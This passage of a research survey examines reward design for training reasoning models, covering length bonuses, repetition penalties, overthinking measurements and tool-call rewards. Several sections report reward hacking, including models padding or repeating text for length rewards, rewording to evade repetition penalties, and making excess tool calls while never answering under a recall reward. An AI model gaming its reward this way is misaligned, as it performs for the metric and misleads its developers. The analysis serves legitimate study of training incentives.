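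p(1 + k) − 10k(1 − p) = p + k(11p − 10)

The bracket is negative when p is below 10/11, or about 91%. For any question the model solves less often than that, a longer response gets a higher reward on average, even if the extra text never changes an answer. Going from 3,584 to 7,168 tokens adds about 3.5 to the average reward at p = 0, about 1.6 at p = 50%, and only 0.04 at p = 90%. The −10 penalty for reaching the limit is the main thing that keeps responses from growing to fill the window.

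The penalty at the limit seems to have worked. Response length and training accuracy were much steadier than with the plain reward, and Llama-3.1-8B did better on the test benchmarks.

With more training, though, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They noticed that the pressure to write more, and the resulting repetition, were strongest when training accuracy was low. The formula predicts this, since the gain from extra length is largest on questions the model can't solve.

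They responded with a repetition penalty. When a response repeated a sequence of 40 tokens, each token in the repeat received a penalty of 0.05. By the formula above, a wrong answer gains at most about 0.0011 per extra token, so the penalty for copying a passage word for word was about 45 times the possible gain. The penalty applied only to the repeated tokens, which gave the training algorithm better information about which text to discourage. Responses became shorter and test scores improved, so padding must have made up much of the lost text. However, only exact repeats count, so a model could escape the penalty by restating the same point in different words.

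Yeo and colleagues also tried rewarding longer correct answers more. The reward for a correct answer rose from 0 at length zero to 10 at the length limit, and a wrong answer earned 0 at any length. Length therefore determined the whole reward for a correct answer, whereas the bonus for correct answers in the earlier worked example added at most 0.625 to a base reward of 1. Length grew explosively even with the repetition penalty, and test scores fell somewhat because the model had become worse at finishing within the window.

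Two other settings kept the original shape but raised the reward for correct answers, one to between 5 and 6 and the other to between 9 and 10. Responses were longer with the lower reward, which Yeo and colleagues describe as a kind of risk aversion. Halfway through the window, an answer has a positive expected reward if its chance of being right is above 48% under the lower reward, or above 34% under the higher one. A model trained with the lower reward therefore has more incentive to keep checking before it answers.

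Some of their other results are relevant to the word reward in the STILL report. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly, without the imitation stage, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but its use of "wait", "alternatively" and "recheck" did not rise significantly. In another run, they changed how PPO spreads credit for a correct answer, so that tokens far from the end received very little. The model then wrote "alternatively" more often and gave up on approaches quickly, and it scored 47.9% on MATH-500, against 57.8% with full credit. Counting such words is evidently a poor measure of reasoning, which makes it more likely that the cap explains why the word reward did no harm.

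### Training on format and length alone

The best case for a length reward comes from Xin and colleagues, whose reward for format and length contained no information about correctness. A response earned 1 if it put its final answer in the designated box and the contents were a valid mathematical expression. It could then earn a length reward, which depended on x, the fraction of the maximum length that the response used:

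- if x ≤ p, length reward = 1 − (1 − x/p)²
- if x > p, length reward = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))²

The turning point p was usually 0.5 and the maximum length was 3,072 tokens. The length reward was therefore 0.75 at 768 tokens, 1 at 1,536, 0.5 at 2,304 and −1 at the limit. The total reward for a response with the wrong format could not exceed 0.

They compared this with training on correct answers and with training on format alone. Each score below is the average of a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another set of American competition problems. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 17,000.

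| Starting model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker version) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral version) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

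Three of the six models did slightly better when trained with a combined reward for format and length than with a reward for matching the answer key. This seems surprising at first, because a nonsensical 1,536-token solution with a boxed number would have earned the full reward.

Most of the improvement came from format. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on format alone accounts for 15.0 of the 20.2 points gained, mostly in the first 15 training steps. Before training, 87.3% of this model's randomly sampled MATH-500 responses had a valid format and 61.7% were correct. After training on format alone, 96.3% had a valid format and 70.1% were correct. Much of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish its solution and put the answer where the grading program would find it.

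This could only work because the model already knew how to solve many of the problems. Xin and colleagues gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each question, and it solved 94.0% of MATH-500 and 63.3% of AIME 2024 at least once. After training on format and length, the figures were 94.4% and 66.7%. Training made the model more reliable on a single attempt but hardly changed the set of problems it could solve. Xin and colleagues accept that the method should do little for a model that lacks the underlying ability.

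The evidence for the length term itself is weaker. It added 5.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.3 for Llama, but only 0.1 for the largest model and 0.5 for DeepSeek-Math. Xin and colleagues also tried replacing the length reward's curve with two straight lines that matched the original curve at zero, at the peak and at the limit. The 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 51.0, slightly below the 51.6 it had reached with the format reward alone. They conclude that the exact shape of the curve makes little difference. It is equally plausible that the benefit of the length term is small compared with the variation between runs.

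The tests are small enough that a few questions can noticeably change the averages. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, each model answered each question once, and AIME counts for a third of the average. With the 7-billion-parameter model, format-and-length training scored 3.8 points higher than answer-key training, but 2.2 of those points came from two extra AIME questions. On three newer or less widely circulated test sets, which the Qwen models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining, format-and-length training averaged 18.8 and answer-key training averaged 16.3. Two AIME 2025 questions made up most of that difference, and answer-key training did better on one of the three sets.

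Xin and colleagues also claim that their method achieves more than 90% of the performance of answer-key training for every model, but they compare final scores, which include what the model could already do before training. Their method needs no answers, yet it still produces much of the improvement that answer-key training does: 78% for the largest Qwen model, 85% for Llama and 88% for Mistral.

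The experiment is a limited test of rewarding long reasoning, because the ideal length was only 1,536 tokens. Responses first shortened for about 30 steps as the model learned the format, then grew by 14% as the length reward took effect. Setting the turning point anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 made little difference. Setting it to 1.0 removed the penalty for long responses, and responses grew to the limit, as they had with the STILL report's length reward. At 0.1, responses kept shrinking and accuracy eventually declined.

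Repetition occurred here but was not a general problem. In one response, the model set up an equation whose only solution was x = 0, which the question ruled out. It then twice wrote that it would solve the problem step by step again and repeated the same lines.

### A length reward in a released model

At least one company has used a length reward to train a model it released. According to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate long reasoning, then used GRPO to produce a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The second stage ran for only 90 steps on about 6,000 maths problems.

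The reward was an adaptation of the cosine reward. A wrong answer earned −1 at length zero, rising to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens, after which extra length earned nothing. A correct answer earned 1 at any length up to 25,600 tokens, and then progressively less, down to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. There was also a small penalty for repeating the same five-word sequences more than five times. The three schemes treat unfinished responses very differently:

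| Scheme | Correct answer, short to long | Wrong answer, short to long | Response cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, length reward | 1 to 2 | −1 to 0 | 0, if counted as wrong |
| Yeo and colleagues, main settings | 2 to 1 | −10 to 0 | −10 |
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | 1 to 0.5 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 |

Microsoft's reward gave a response that hit the length limit the same score as a wrong answer of 3,702 tokens. Padding a wrong answer could raise its score by at most 0.5, whereas turning a long wrong answer into a correct one raised it by up to 1.5.

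Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 78.0% on AIME 2025, and the version without reinforcement learning scored 63.1%. Microsoft averaged 50 runs for each, which makes the comparison much more reliable than one based on a single attempt. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote responses about 1.5 times as long on average across the reasoning benchmarks. The extra length brought much smaller gains outside mathematics. Accuracy did not improve on calendar planning, a logic puzzle called 3SAT or two tests of spatial reasoning, and programming scores were slightly lower.

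These results don't show how much the length reward contributed, because the same 90 steps also rewarded correct answers and there is no matching run without the length term. The cause of the growth in length is also hard to determine. Microsoft credits the reward for wrong answers lengthening faster than correct ones. But the bonus stopped at 3,702 tokens, while a growing share of responses reached the length limit, which was more than eight times higher. Microsoft also used GRPO's original formula, whose length bias could explain some of the growth beyond 3,702 tokens.

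### Later tests

In *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, Pradipta tested a reward modelled on the cosine reward, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,000 grade-school maths problems. Models rewarded only for accuracy and format averaged 48.4% on the test set. When Pradipta added the length term and a small reward for varied wording, the average fell to 22.8%. Three of the five runs collapsed, with the models writing long text that had almost no content.

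The experiment shows how much damage a small bonus can do. The length term could change the total reward by at most 0.1, while a correct answer was worth 0.8. One likely reason for the damage is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in length and wording when all six responses to a question are wrong. The result is not evidence against the original cosine reward, because the thesis's formula gives a higher reward to longer correct answers, the arrangement that had caused explosive growth for Yeo and colleagues.

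Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, had more success with a narrower reward. They argue that a model seldom learns to explore a problem at length because it seldom writes long responses. If the model has some minimum chance of stopping at every token, the probability of reaching a given length shrinks exponentially as that length increases. So they set a target length for each question, equal to the length of the starting model's response plus a fixed increment. Correct answers get no length bonus, but a wrong answer loses one point for every 30,000 tokens it falls short of the target, so an answer 3,000 tokens too short loses 0.1. Going past the target earns nothing extra. A separate penalty applies when a response keeps repeating the same ten-token sequences.

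On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.4% when trained with GSPO alone and 53.8% with the added terms. GSPO's averaging rule can limit response length, so part of this gain may come from offsetting that effect. The gains with two versions of GRPO were smaller, at 3.3 and 2.7 points, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 18.7% to 16.4% with the standard version. Adding the terms to GSPO raised the averages of two other models by 2.0 and 3.0 points.

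Several differences from the STILL experiments could explain the better result. Qwen3-4B-Base had not learned to write long reasoning, so it had more room to improve. The bonus was tiny and ended at the target. Wang and colleagues also limited responses to 8,192 tokens in training but allowed about 32,000 in testing, so a model that had learned to write more was unlikely to be cut off before it answered.

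They also ran the length term without the repetition penalty. Accuracy still rose, which is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that rewarding length can help. But the share of distinct ten-token sequences in the responses fell, so the model was meeting part of its target by repeating itself. Rewarding the number of distinct sequences directly did not solve this, because the model learned to exploit that reward too.

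## How much of a model's reasoning is wasted

Waste is easy to see when a model pads a response by repeating the same ten tokens. Most wasted reasoning is harder to recognise, because a passage that rechecks an answer or tries a second method looks much the same whether or not it was necessary.

Wrong answers are usually longer than right ones, as the STILL report found. This doesn't show how much reasoning is wasted, or that longer reasoning causes errors, because hard questions cause both long responses and wrong answers. Suppose a model always writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and always writes 10,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. Its long responses are wrong six times as often as its short ones, even if length never changes an answer.

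Comparing several responses to the same question removes this problem, but an early error may still make a response longer because the model keeps running into contradictions. The best evidence comes from experiments that change how much a model reasons about a given question.

### Stopping a response early

In an early study of overthinking, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached the answer within 39 tokens, then solved the problem twelve more times, including once in binary and once in Roman numerals, using 901 tokens in total. The researchers also split QwQ's and R1's responses to three sets of maths problems into successive solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. In the rest, a later solution supplied the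 correct answer, so the checking had some value. Both models wrote more solutions for easier problems, with QwQ averaging 3.7 on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.0 on the two hardest.

This approach works only when a model states an answer and then keeps reasoning. The truncation method, which is more general, cuts the chain of thought at successive points, inserts an end-of-reasoning marker, and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. This produces a curve for each response, showing accuracy against the amount of reasoning kept.

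Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, applied the method to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 963 questions. The software cut every response at paragraph breaks, about 256 tokens apart, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens kept at cut k, P(k) the fraction of correct answers there, and n the end of the reasoning. If k* is the earliest cut at which P(k) reaches its highest value, then:

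redundant length = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

lost accuracy = P(k*) − P(n)

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Its accuracy first reaches its peak, 15 correct answers out of 16, after 4,000 tokens and ends at 12 out of 16. The redundant length is 60% and the lost accuracy is about 19 percentage points. The averages over the six models were as follows.

| Test | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with all of it | Redundant length | Lost accuracy (points) |
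|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3,678 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 13,121 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5,668 | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10,659 | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| Average | 8,281 | 36.3% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.0 |

Across the six models, the redundant share of reasoning length ranged from 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B, and lost accuracy ranged from 5.6 to 13.4 points. More redundancy did not mean more lost accuracy. Qwen3-30B lost the least accuracy, and the rank correlation between the two measures was weakly negative, at −0.33, across all 24 combinations of model and test. On MATH-500, models typically found the answer early, and most of their tokens came afterward, which cost money but rarely changed the answer.

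Both measures probably overstate the waste, because they compare the end of each response with its best point, chosen in hindsight. Suppose that halfway through each response, a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one of which is right. It later settles on the right answer in half its responses and the wrong one in the other half. Average accuracy stays at 50%, but each response that ends wrong shows a loss of 50 points and the others show none, so the average lost accuracy is 25 points.

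Sampling noise also inflates the estimates, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. When Guan and colleagues recalculated the results with only 4 answers per cut, redundant length rose to 74.7% and lost accuracy rose to 11.1 points. Both figures were still falling as the number of answers increased from 12 to 16, so more answers would presumably lower them further.

Guan and colleagues got a better estimate of how much accuracy a model could recover by calculating the best possible results if someone who knew the correct answers decided when it should stop. Full reasoning scored about 72%. Choosing the best token limit for each question raised this to about 76%, and choosing a stopping point for each response raised it to about 81%. Matching the accuracy of full reasoning took 35% of the tokens with a limit for each question, and 14% with a stopping point for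 each response. Most of the reasoning is therefore unnecessary in principle, but a model answering a new question can't use the correct answer to decide when to stop. The three published stopping methods they tested all fell short of these ideal results.

The right stopping point also differs between attempts. When the same model answered the same question twice, the redundant share of its response differed by 20 percentage points on average, so a rule such as "cut the last 60%" would remove useful reasoning from many responses.

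### Right answers that turn wrong

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, divide overthinking into two kinds. In both, the model reaches the right answer and keeps reasoning. It still ends with the right answer in verbose overthinking, but ends with a wrong one in harmful overthinking. They looked for both kinds, mainly in models that answer questions about images, by truncating the reasoning at every line break and noting where the correct answer first appeared.

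They also tested two text-only models. One of them, Qwen3, scored 37.0% on GPQA with no reasoning and 55.8% with its full reasoning, but would have scored 77.9% if it had stopped at the first correct answer. On AIME 2025, the corresponding figures were 25.0%, 58.3% and 91.7%. By this measure, on a third of the AIME questions the model reached the right answer but finished with a wrong one.

However, stopping at the first correct answer also gives credit for lucky guesses. On a question with four options, five independent guesses will include the right one 76% of the time, and Qwen3's responses on GPQA had an average of 125 places to guess. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking less often there than on open questions (11% against 24%). This is a reasonable reply, and a blind guess at a three-digit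 AIME answer is very unlikely to be right. But a model halfway through a problem may have narrowed the answer to a few candidates, and open questions may also be harder. The true rate of harmful overthinking is probably well above zero but below the measured rate.

A simple remedy is to stop the model once its answer has stayed the same for several steps. On the image questions, requiring two unchanged answers removed much of the verbose kind of overthinking, shortening the average response from 17.2 steps to 5.1, while accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. The harmful kind, in which a response reaches a right answer but ends with a wrong one, rose from 10.1% of responses to 14.1%, and to 18.4% when five unchanged answers were required. One likely reason is that some responses lose the right answer and later recover it, and stopping early prevents the recovery.

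Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify the errors in 4,842 harmful responses to image questions. Most errors came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, such as drawing a conclusion that contradicted the preceding explanation. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any model on any test.

### Which kinds of reflection go with failure

If harmful reasoning had a recognisable style, a developer could discourage it without penalising length. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a style in 960 responses by a 4-billion-parameter model to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It sorted the responses into five groups by length and compared right and wrong answers within each group.

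Wrong answers reused the same numbers in calculations more often than right ones, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the model recomputing results it already had. Wrong answers had 1.5 to 3 times the rate of right ones in every group but the longest. In the shortest group, this happened 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong answers and 4.9 times in right ones. Words of hesitation such as "wait" appeared about once every 200 words in both right and wrong answers, which is further evidence against rewarding them.

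These comparisons control for length but not for the question, and a problem with more arithmetic may produce both more repeated numbers and more wrong answers. The software also counted a number as recomputed whenever it appeared three or more times near an arithmetic symbol, which can happen in an ordinary derivation.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DASH, which splits a response wherever the model commits to an answer. Training encourages the stretches that lead to a right answer and discourages those that lead to a wrong one. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy on one of them fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Response length hardly changed, but the model announced a change of approach 41% less often and pointed out contradictions in its own reasoning 13% more often. Lee and colleagues argue that noticing a contradiction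 is useful when the model then resolves it. The gain in accuracy is small, but the experiment shows that training can change what a model does with roughly the same number of tokens.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) offers a different explanation for long wrong answers, which it calls underthinking. It reports that QwQ and R1 switched approaches more often in their wrong responses to maths problems and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A response can therefore be very long and still contain too little work on any one idea, and a length limit alone would not fix that.

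### Making models reason for longer

Truncation shows what a model could have done with less reasoning. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also tested what happens with more. They had two 32-billion-parameter models reason for set lengths, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. At the limit, the software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning.

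| Reasoning tokens | R1-based model on AIME | s1-32B on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Both models improved rapidly at first, levelled off and then declined slightly. Harder problems benefited from more reasoning. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and about 7,500 for the hardest.

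The early improvement is large and agrees with the truncation results. The later decline is much less certain, so it is weak evidence that reasoning past 12,000 tokens does harm. Several of the figures don't fit together. Zhou and colleagues used 60 AIME problems and settings that produce a single fixed answer to each, so every score should be a whole number of problems, but 55.8% of 60 is 33.5. The R1-based model's drop after 12,000 tokens amounts to about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also count how often answers turned from right to wrong between each length and 16,000 tokens. That total should shrink as the starting length rises, but it grows from 31 to 83. By their count, the R1-based model answered about 55% of AIME and MATH-500 questions correctly when it chose its own length, but Guan and colleagues measured 94.8% on MATH-500 alone for what appears to be the same model.

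The evidence that reasoning helps on hard questions is much stronger. In the study by Guan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved 0.6% of AIME problems when it had to answer immediately and 75.6% with its full reasoning. Some of this gap may arise because the model was trained to reason before answering, but a separate prompt asking for a direct answer gave similarly low scores. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models without a separate reasoning stage scored 81% to 97% on easy questions but only 4% to 32% on hard ones.

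These findings are compatible with 64% of a response's length being redundant. A model may need the first 4,000 tokens to solve a problem and gain nothing from the next 6,000.

### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more reasoning might hurt performance and tested nine models from 2025 on them. In one set-up, they prompted the models for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they set no amount, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

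The simplest task asks the model to count the fruits it has, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also includes irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% right with long reasoning, in both set-ups. DeepSeek-R1 did far worse. With five irrelevant statements, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest.

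R1's accuracy fell with longer reasoning on this task only when it set its own length, not when it was asked to reason more. This suggests that confusion made some responses both long and wrong. The test is not decisive, because asking for more reasoning only modestly affected how much the models wrote. The evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy is stronger for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy fell in both set-ups.

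In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades poorly. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of real students largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, longer responses to the same puzzle were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and R1, but o3 did better on the largest puzzles when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, longer reasoning did no harm. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to reveal the problem, so the results show that it exists but not how common it is.

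Models can also waste reasoning on questions that test recall, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that more reasoning does not reliably raise accuracy on questions that depend on detailed knowledge.

Software agents can often run something and look at the result instead of reasoning further. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) use "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning instead of such feedback. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rate overthinking from 0 to 10 in 4,018 attempts to fix real software bugs, without telling it whether each attempt had succeeded. Agents scored high when they kept planning without acting, issued several dependent commands without waiting for the results, or gave up based on their own predictions.

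Attempts with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs, but difficulty could also explain this, since a hard bug may make an agent both plan more and fail. Comparing attempts at the same bugs gives stronger evidence. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the bugs at its low reasoning setting. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each bug and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%.

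Yet o1 also did better when it reasoned more. At its high setting it fixed 29.1% of the bugs, although the run cost $1,400 instead of $400. The harmful behaviour Cuadron and colleagues identified is therefore different from using many reasoning tokens. An agent could benefit from more reasoning as long as it also checked its work against the real program.

Tasks that require a model to keep track of an exact state are another possible exception. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles that are solved by rearranging items in a sequence of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. Guo and colleagues argue that errors accumulate as the model loses track of the arrangement, and that extended reasoning causes the failure.

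But puzzles that need more moves are also harder, so these results have the same confound as the comparison of right and wrong answers. When Guo and colleagues encouraged models to reason for longer, accuracy changed by only 0.8 points. The experiment supports their practical advice better than their claim about the cause. Models that could use outside programs solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% for models that relied on written reasoning. Guo and colleagues also say that longer reasoning is not always harmful, and they expect it to help when a task needs few steps.

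### Whether tokens measure effort

Token count measures a response's length exactly, but it is a poor measure of how much useful work the response contains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which response length often depended on how closely a problem resembled the training data rather than on how much computation it required. In other experiments, models wrote more as puzzles became harder, up to a point, and then wrote less even though they were well below their length limit. The survey also reports that reflection after a first answer mostly confirms it. Training on examples that contain reflection can still help, because it makes the first answer more accurate.

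Response length can also depend on how difficult a question looks. In the fruit-counting task, adding irrelevant statements made responses longer, although the question remained trivial. On many of Caldarella and colleagues' image questions, a model could give the right answer before writing any reasoning, but still wrote a long response.

An effort reward based on tokens therefore gives the thirteenth solution to 2 + 3 as much credit as the first. Subtracting the redundant tokens would improve the reward, but a program can count them only for questions with known answers, where an outcome reward is already possible.

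### Which rewards caused the waste

These measurements show how much reasoning finished models waste, but not which training reward caused the waste. The six models in the truncation study differ in size, training data and starting model as well as in their rewards, so comparing GPT-OSS-20B's 41% with Qwen3-30B's 74% can't isolate the effect of a reward. Three of the six, which DeepSeek made by training existing models to imitate R1's responses with no reinforcement learning of their own, had redundant lengths of 65% to 69%. A model can evidently learn to reason wastefully from example text without being rewarded for length.

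Lee and colleagues came closest to isolating a cause, because they trained one model in several ways and compared the results. Their experiment shows that training can reduce some habits associated with failure, but not how the original model acquired them. To find that out, researchers would need to train copies of one base model with different rewards, such as a plain outcome reward, a length bonus and GRPO with and without its division by length, and then apply the truncation method to each. The reward experiments in the previous sections covered the training step, but measured only accuracy, total length and repetition, not how much of the reasoning came after the model could already answer correctly.

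## Bonuses for calling tools

A model can get a length bonus by repeating itself. A bonus for tool calls looks harder to exploit, because each call goes to a real program that may return something new. Rewarding tool calls is also better justified than rewarding length. GRPO trains a model by comparing its responses to the same question, so if none of them uses a tool, the model can't learn when the tool would help.

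Tool calls made early in training can also do more harm than good. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of a picture. Before any training with this tool, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 48.4% of questions correctly across six tests without the tool and 41.9% when the tool was available. When it called the tool on a question it could answer without it, it got the question wrong 40% of the time. An outcome reward therefore discourages many of its calls at this stage.

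A model that has already learned to use a tool can almost stop using it during further training. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) further trained Mini-o3, an agent already trained to zoom in on images, on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space. With no bonus for calls, the share of responses that used the tool fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. The tool may still have helped during training, because the same model reached only 58.1% when Kim and colleagues banned it throughout.

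### Three ways to pay for a call

Designers have paid for any call, for calls that accompany a correct answer, and for calls that match a reference list. (Starting a subagent is also a kind of tool call, and developers have paid for that too.) In the formulas below, "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, "called" is 1 if the response used a tool and 0 if not, and b is the size of the bonus:

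any call: reward = correct + b × called

correct answers only: reward = correct × (1 + b × called)

reference list: reward = how well the calls match the list

Suppose the bonus b is 0.1 and a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without a tool. If the model gets the bonus for any call, using the tool raises its expected reward as long as its accuracy with the tool stays above 80%. If the bonus also requires a correct answer, that threshold rises to about 82%. The two bonuses differ much more on a question the model can never solve, because the model still gets the first bonus for calling the tool but never gets the second.

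DeepEyes, an agent that zooms in on images, received its bonus only for correct answers. Pixel Reasoner, a similar agent, received one for any call, but with limits. Kim and colleagues give its formula as:

reward = correct + α × max(H − rate, 0) × called + β × min(N − n, 0)

Here "rate" is the share of the model's attempts at the question that use the tool, and n is the number of calls in the response. The bonus shrinks as the rate rises and reaches zero at the target H. The weight α sets the size of the bonus, and each call beyond N adds a penalty of β.

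### Matching a list of chemistry calls

In August 2026, Dariani, Wu and colleagues's paper *One Policy Is Enough* tested several rewards based on reference lists of program calls. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B, could call 55 programs to answer chemistry questions. A typical question asks for a compound's number in the PubChem database and its molecular weight, so the model must look up the number and pass it to a second program. Each question came with a reference list of the two to six calls needed to answer it, with an average of 3.15.

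Dariani and colleagues trained the model for 100 steps of GRPO, with five responses to each question. They skipped the usual imitation stage so that good habits learned there would not hide flaws in the reward. They then tested the model on 200 new questions.

One reward measured recall, the share of the needed calls that the model made with the right arguments. It charged nothing for extra calls. The trained model made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them went to a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes it ran out of budget without giving an answer. (The limit was 16 turns, so some turns must have contained more than one call.)

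The remedy was to count precision as well, which is the share of the model's calls that were needed. The F1 score combines the two:

precision = matching calls / calls made

recall = matching calls / calls needed

F1 = 2 × matching calls / (calls made + calls needed)

Take a question that needs three calls, with three invented responses:

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls, all matching | 100% | 100% | 100% |
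| 3 calls, 2 matching | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 18 calls, 3 matching | 17% | 100% | 29% |

A recall reward gives the response with 18 calls a perfect score and ranks it above an honest attempt with one mistake, while F1 ranks it last. Another call can never lower recall, so a model rewarded for recall can be expected to keep making calls until something stops it. Under F1, another call raises the expected score only if its chance of matching a needed call is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 80%, that chance must exceed 40%. Once the model has made every needed call, any further call lowers the score.

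This also explains the missing answers. Neither reward depended on the answer, and giving one ended the episode. Under the recall reward, answering meant giving up chances to match another call without penalty, while under F1, stopping kept the score from falling.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls per question | Episodes with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 19.7% | 98.3% | 32.8% | 18.33 | 97% |
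| F1 | 94.3% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 3.06 | 0% |

The scores in this table compare only tool names, while both rewards also checked the arguments. Under the F1 reward, though, the model now missed one needed tool in ten. Two other rewards with a precision term also kept the number of calls close to 3.15. One of them ignored repeated calls to the same tool, but the model still rarely made them, probably because that reward compared only tool names, so a second call to the same tool could earn nothing.

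A model can make the right calls and still answer incorrectly. The F1 reward raised the share of correct answers from 54.0% to 60.0%, while imitating worked examples, with no reinforcement learning, raised it to 65.5%. Doing both gave 68.5%. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, adding the F1 reward after imitation improved the match with the reference calls but lowered correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0%. That drop is only 11 questions, but it fits the fact that the reward never checked whether the model reported its results properly.

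F1 also penalises a call that gathers useful information but isn't on the list. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, instead kept a reward for covering the needed calls and charged only for calls beyond a budget:

charge = α × max(0, calls made − B)/B

The budget B is the number of needed calls plus a margin that grows with the task. If the margin is half the number of needed calls, rounded up, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six, and one that needs three has a budget of five. The penalty for making 18 calls on the second task would then be 2.6α. Abdelaziz and colleagues report that removing this adaptive budget lowered scores by about nine points in total across three tests of tool use.

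### Paying for correct answers that used a tool

A reference list takes a lot of work to make, so a small bonus for correct answers that used a tool is an attractive alternative. Ma and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.1 in their crop-and-zoom study of February 2026. To see its effect, they tested each model with and without the tool at regular points in training and counted how often the tool turned a wrong answer into a right one (a helpful call) or a right answer into a wrong one (a harmful call).

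Without a bonus, training mostly made the tool less harmful. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with the tool rose from 41.9% to 65.4%, but its accuracy without the tool also rose, from 48.4% to 63.4%. Among questions the model could answer without the tool, the share it got wrong when it called the tool fell from 40% to 4%. Among questions it could not answer without the tool, the share it got right when it called the tool rose from 10% to 13%.

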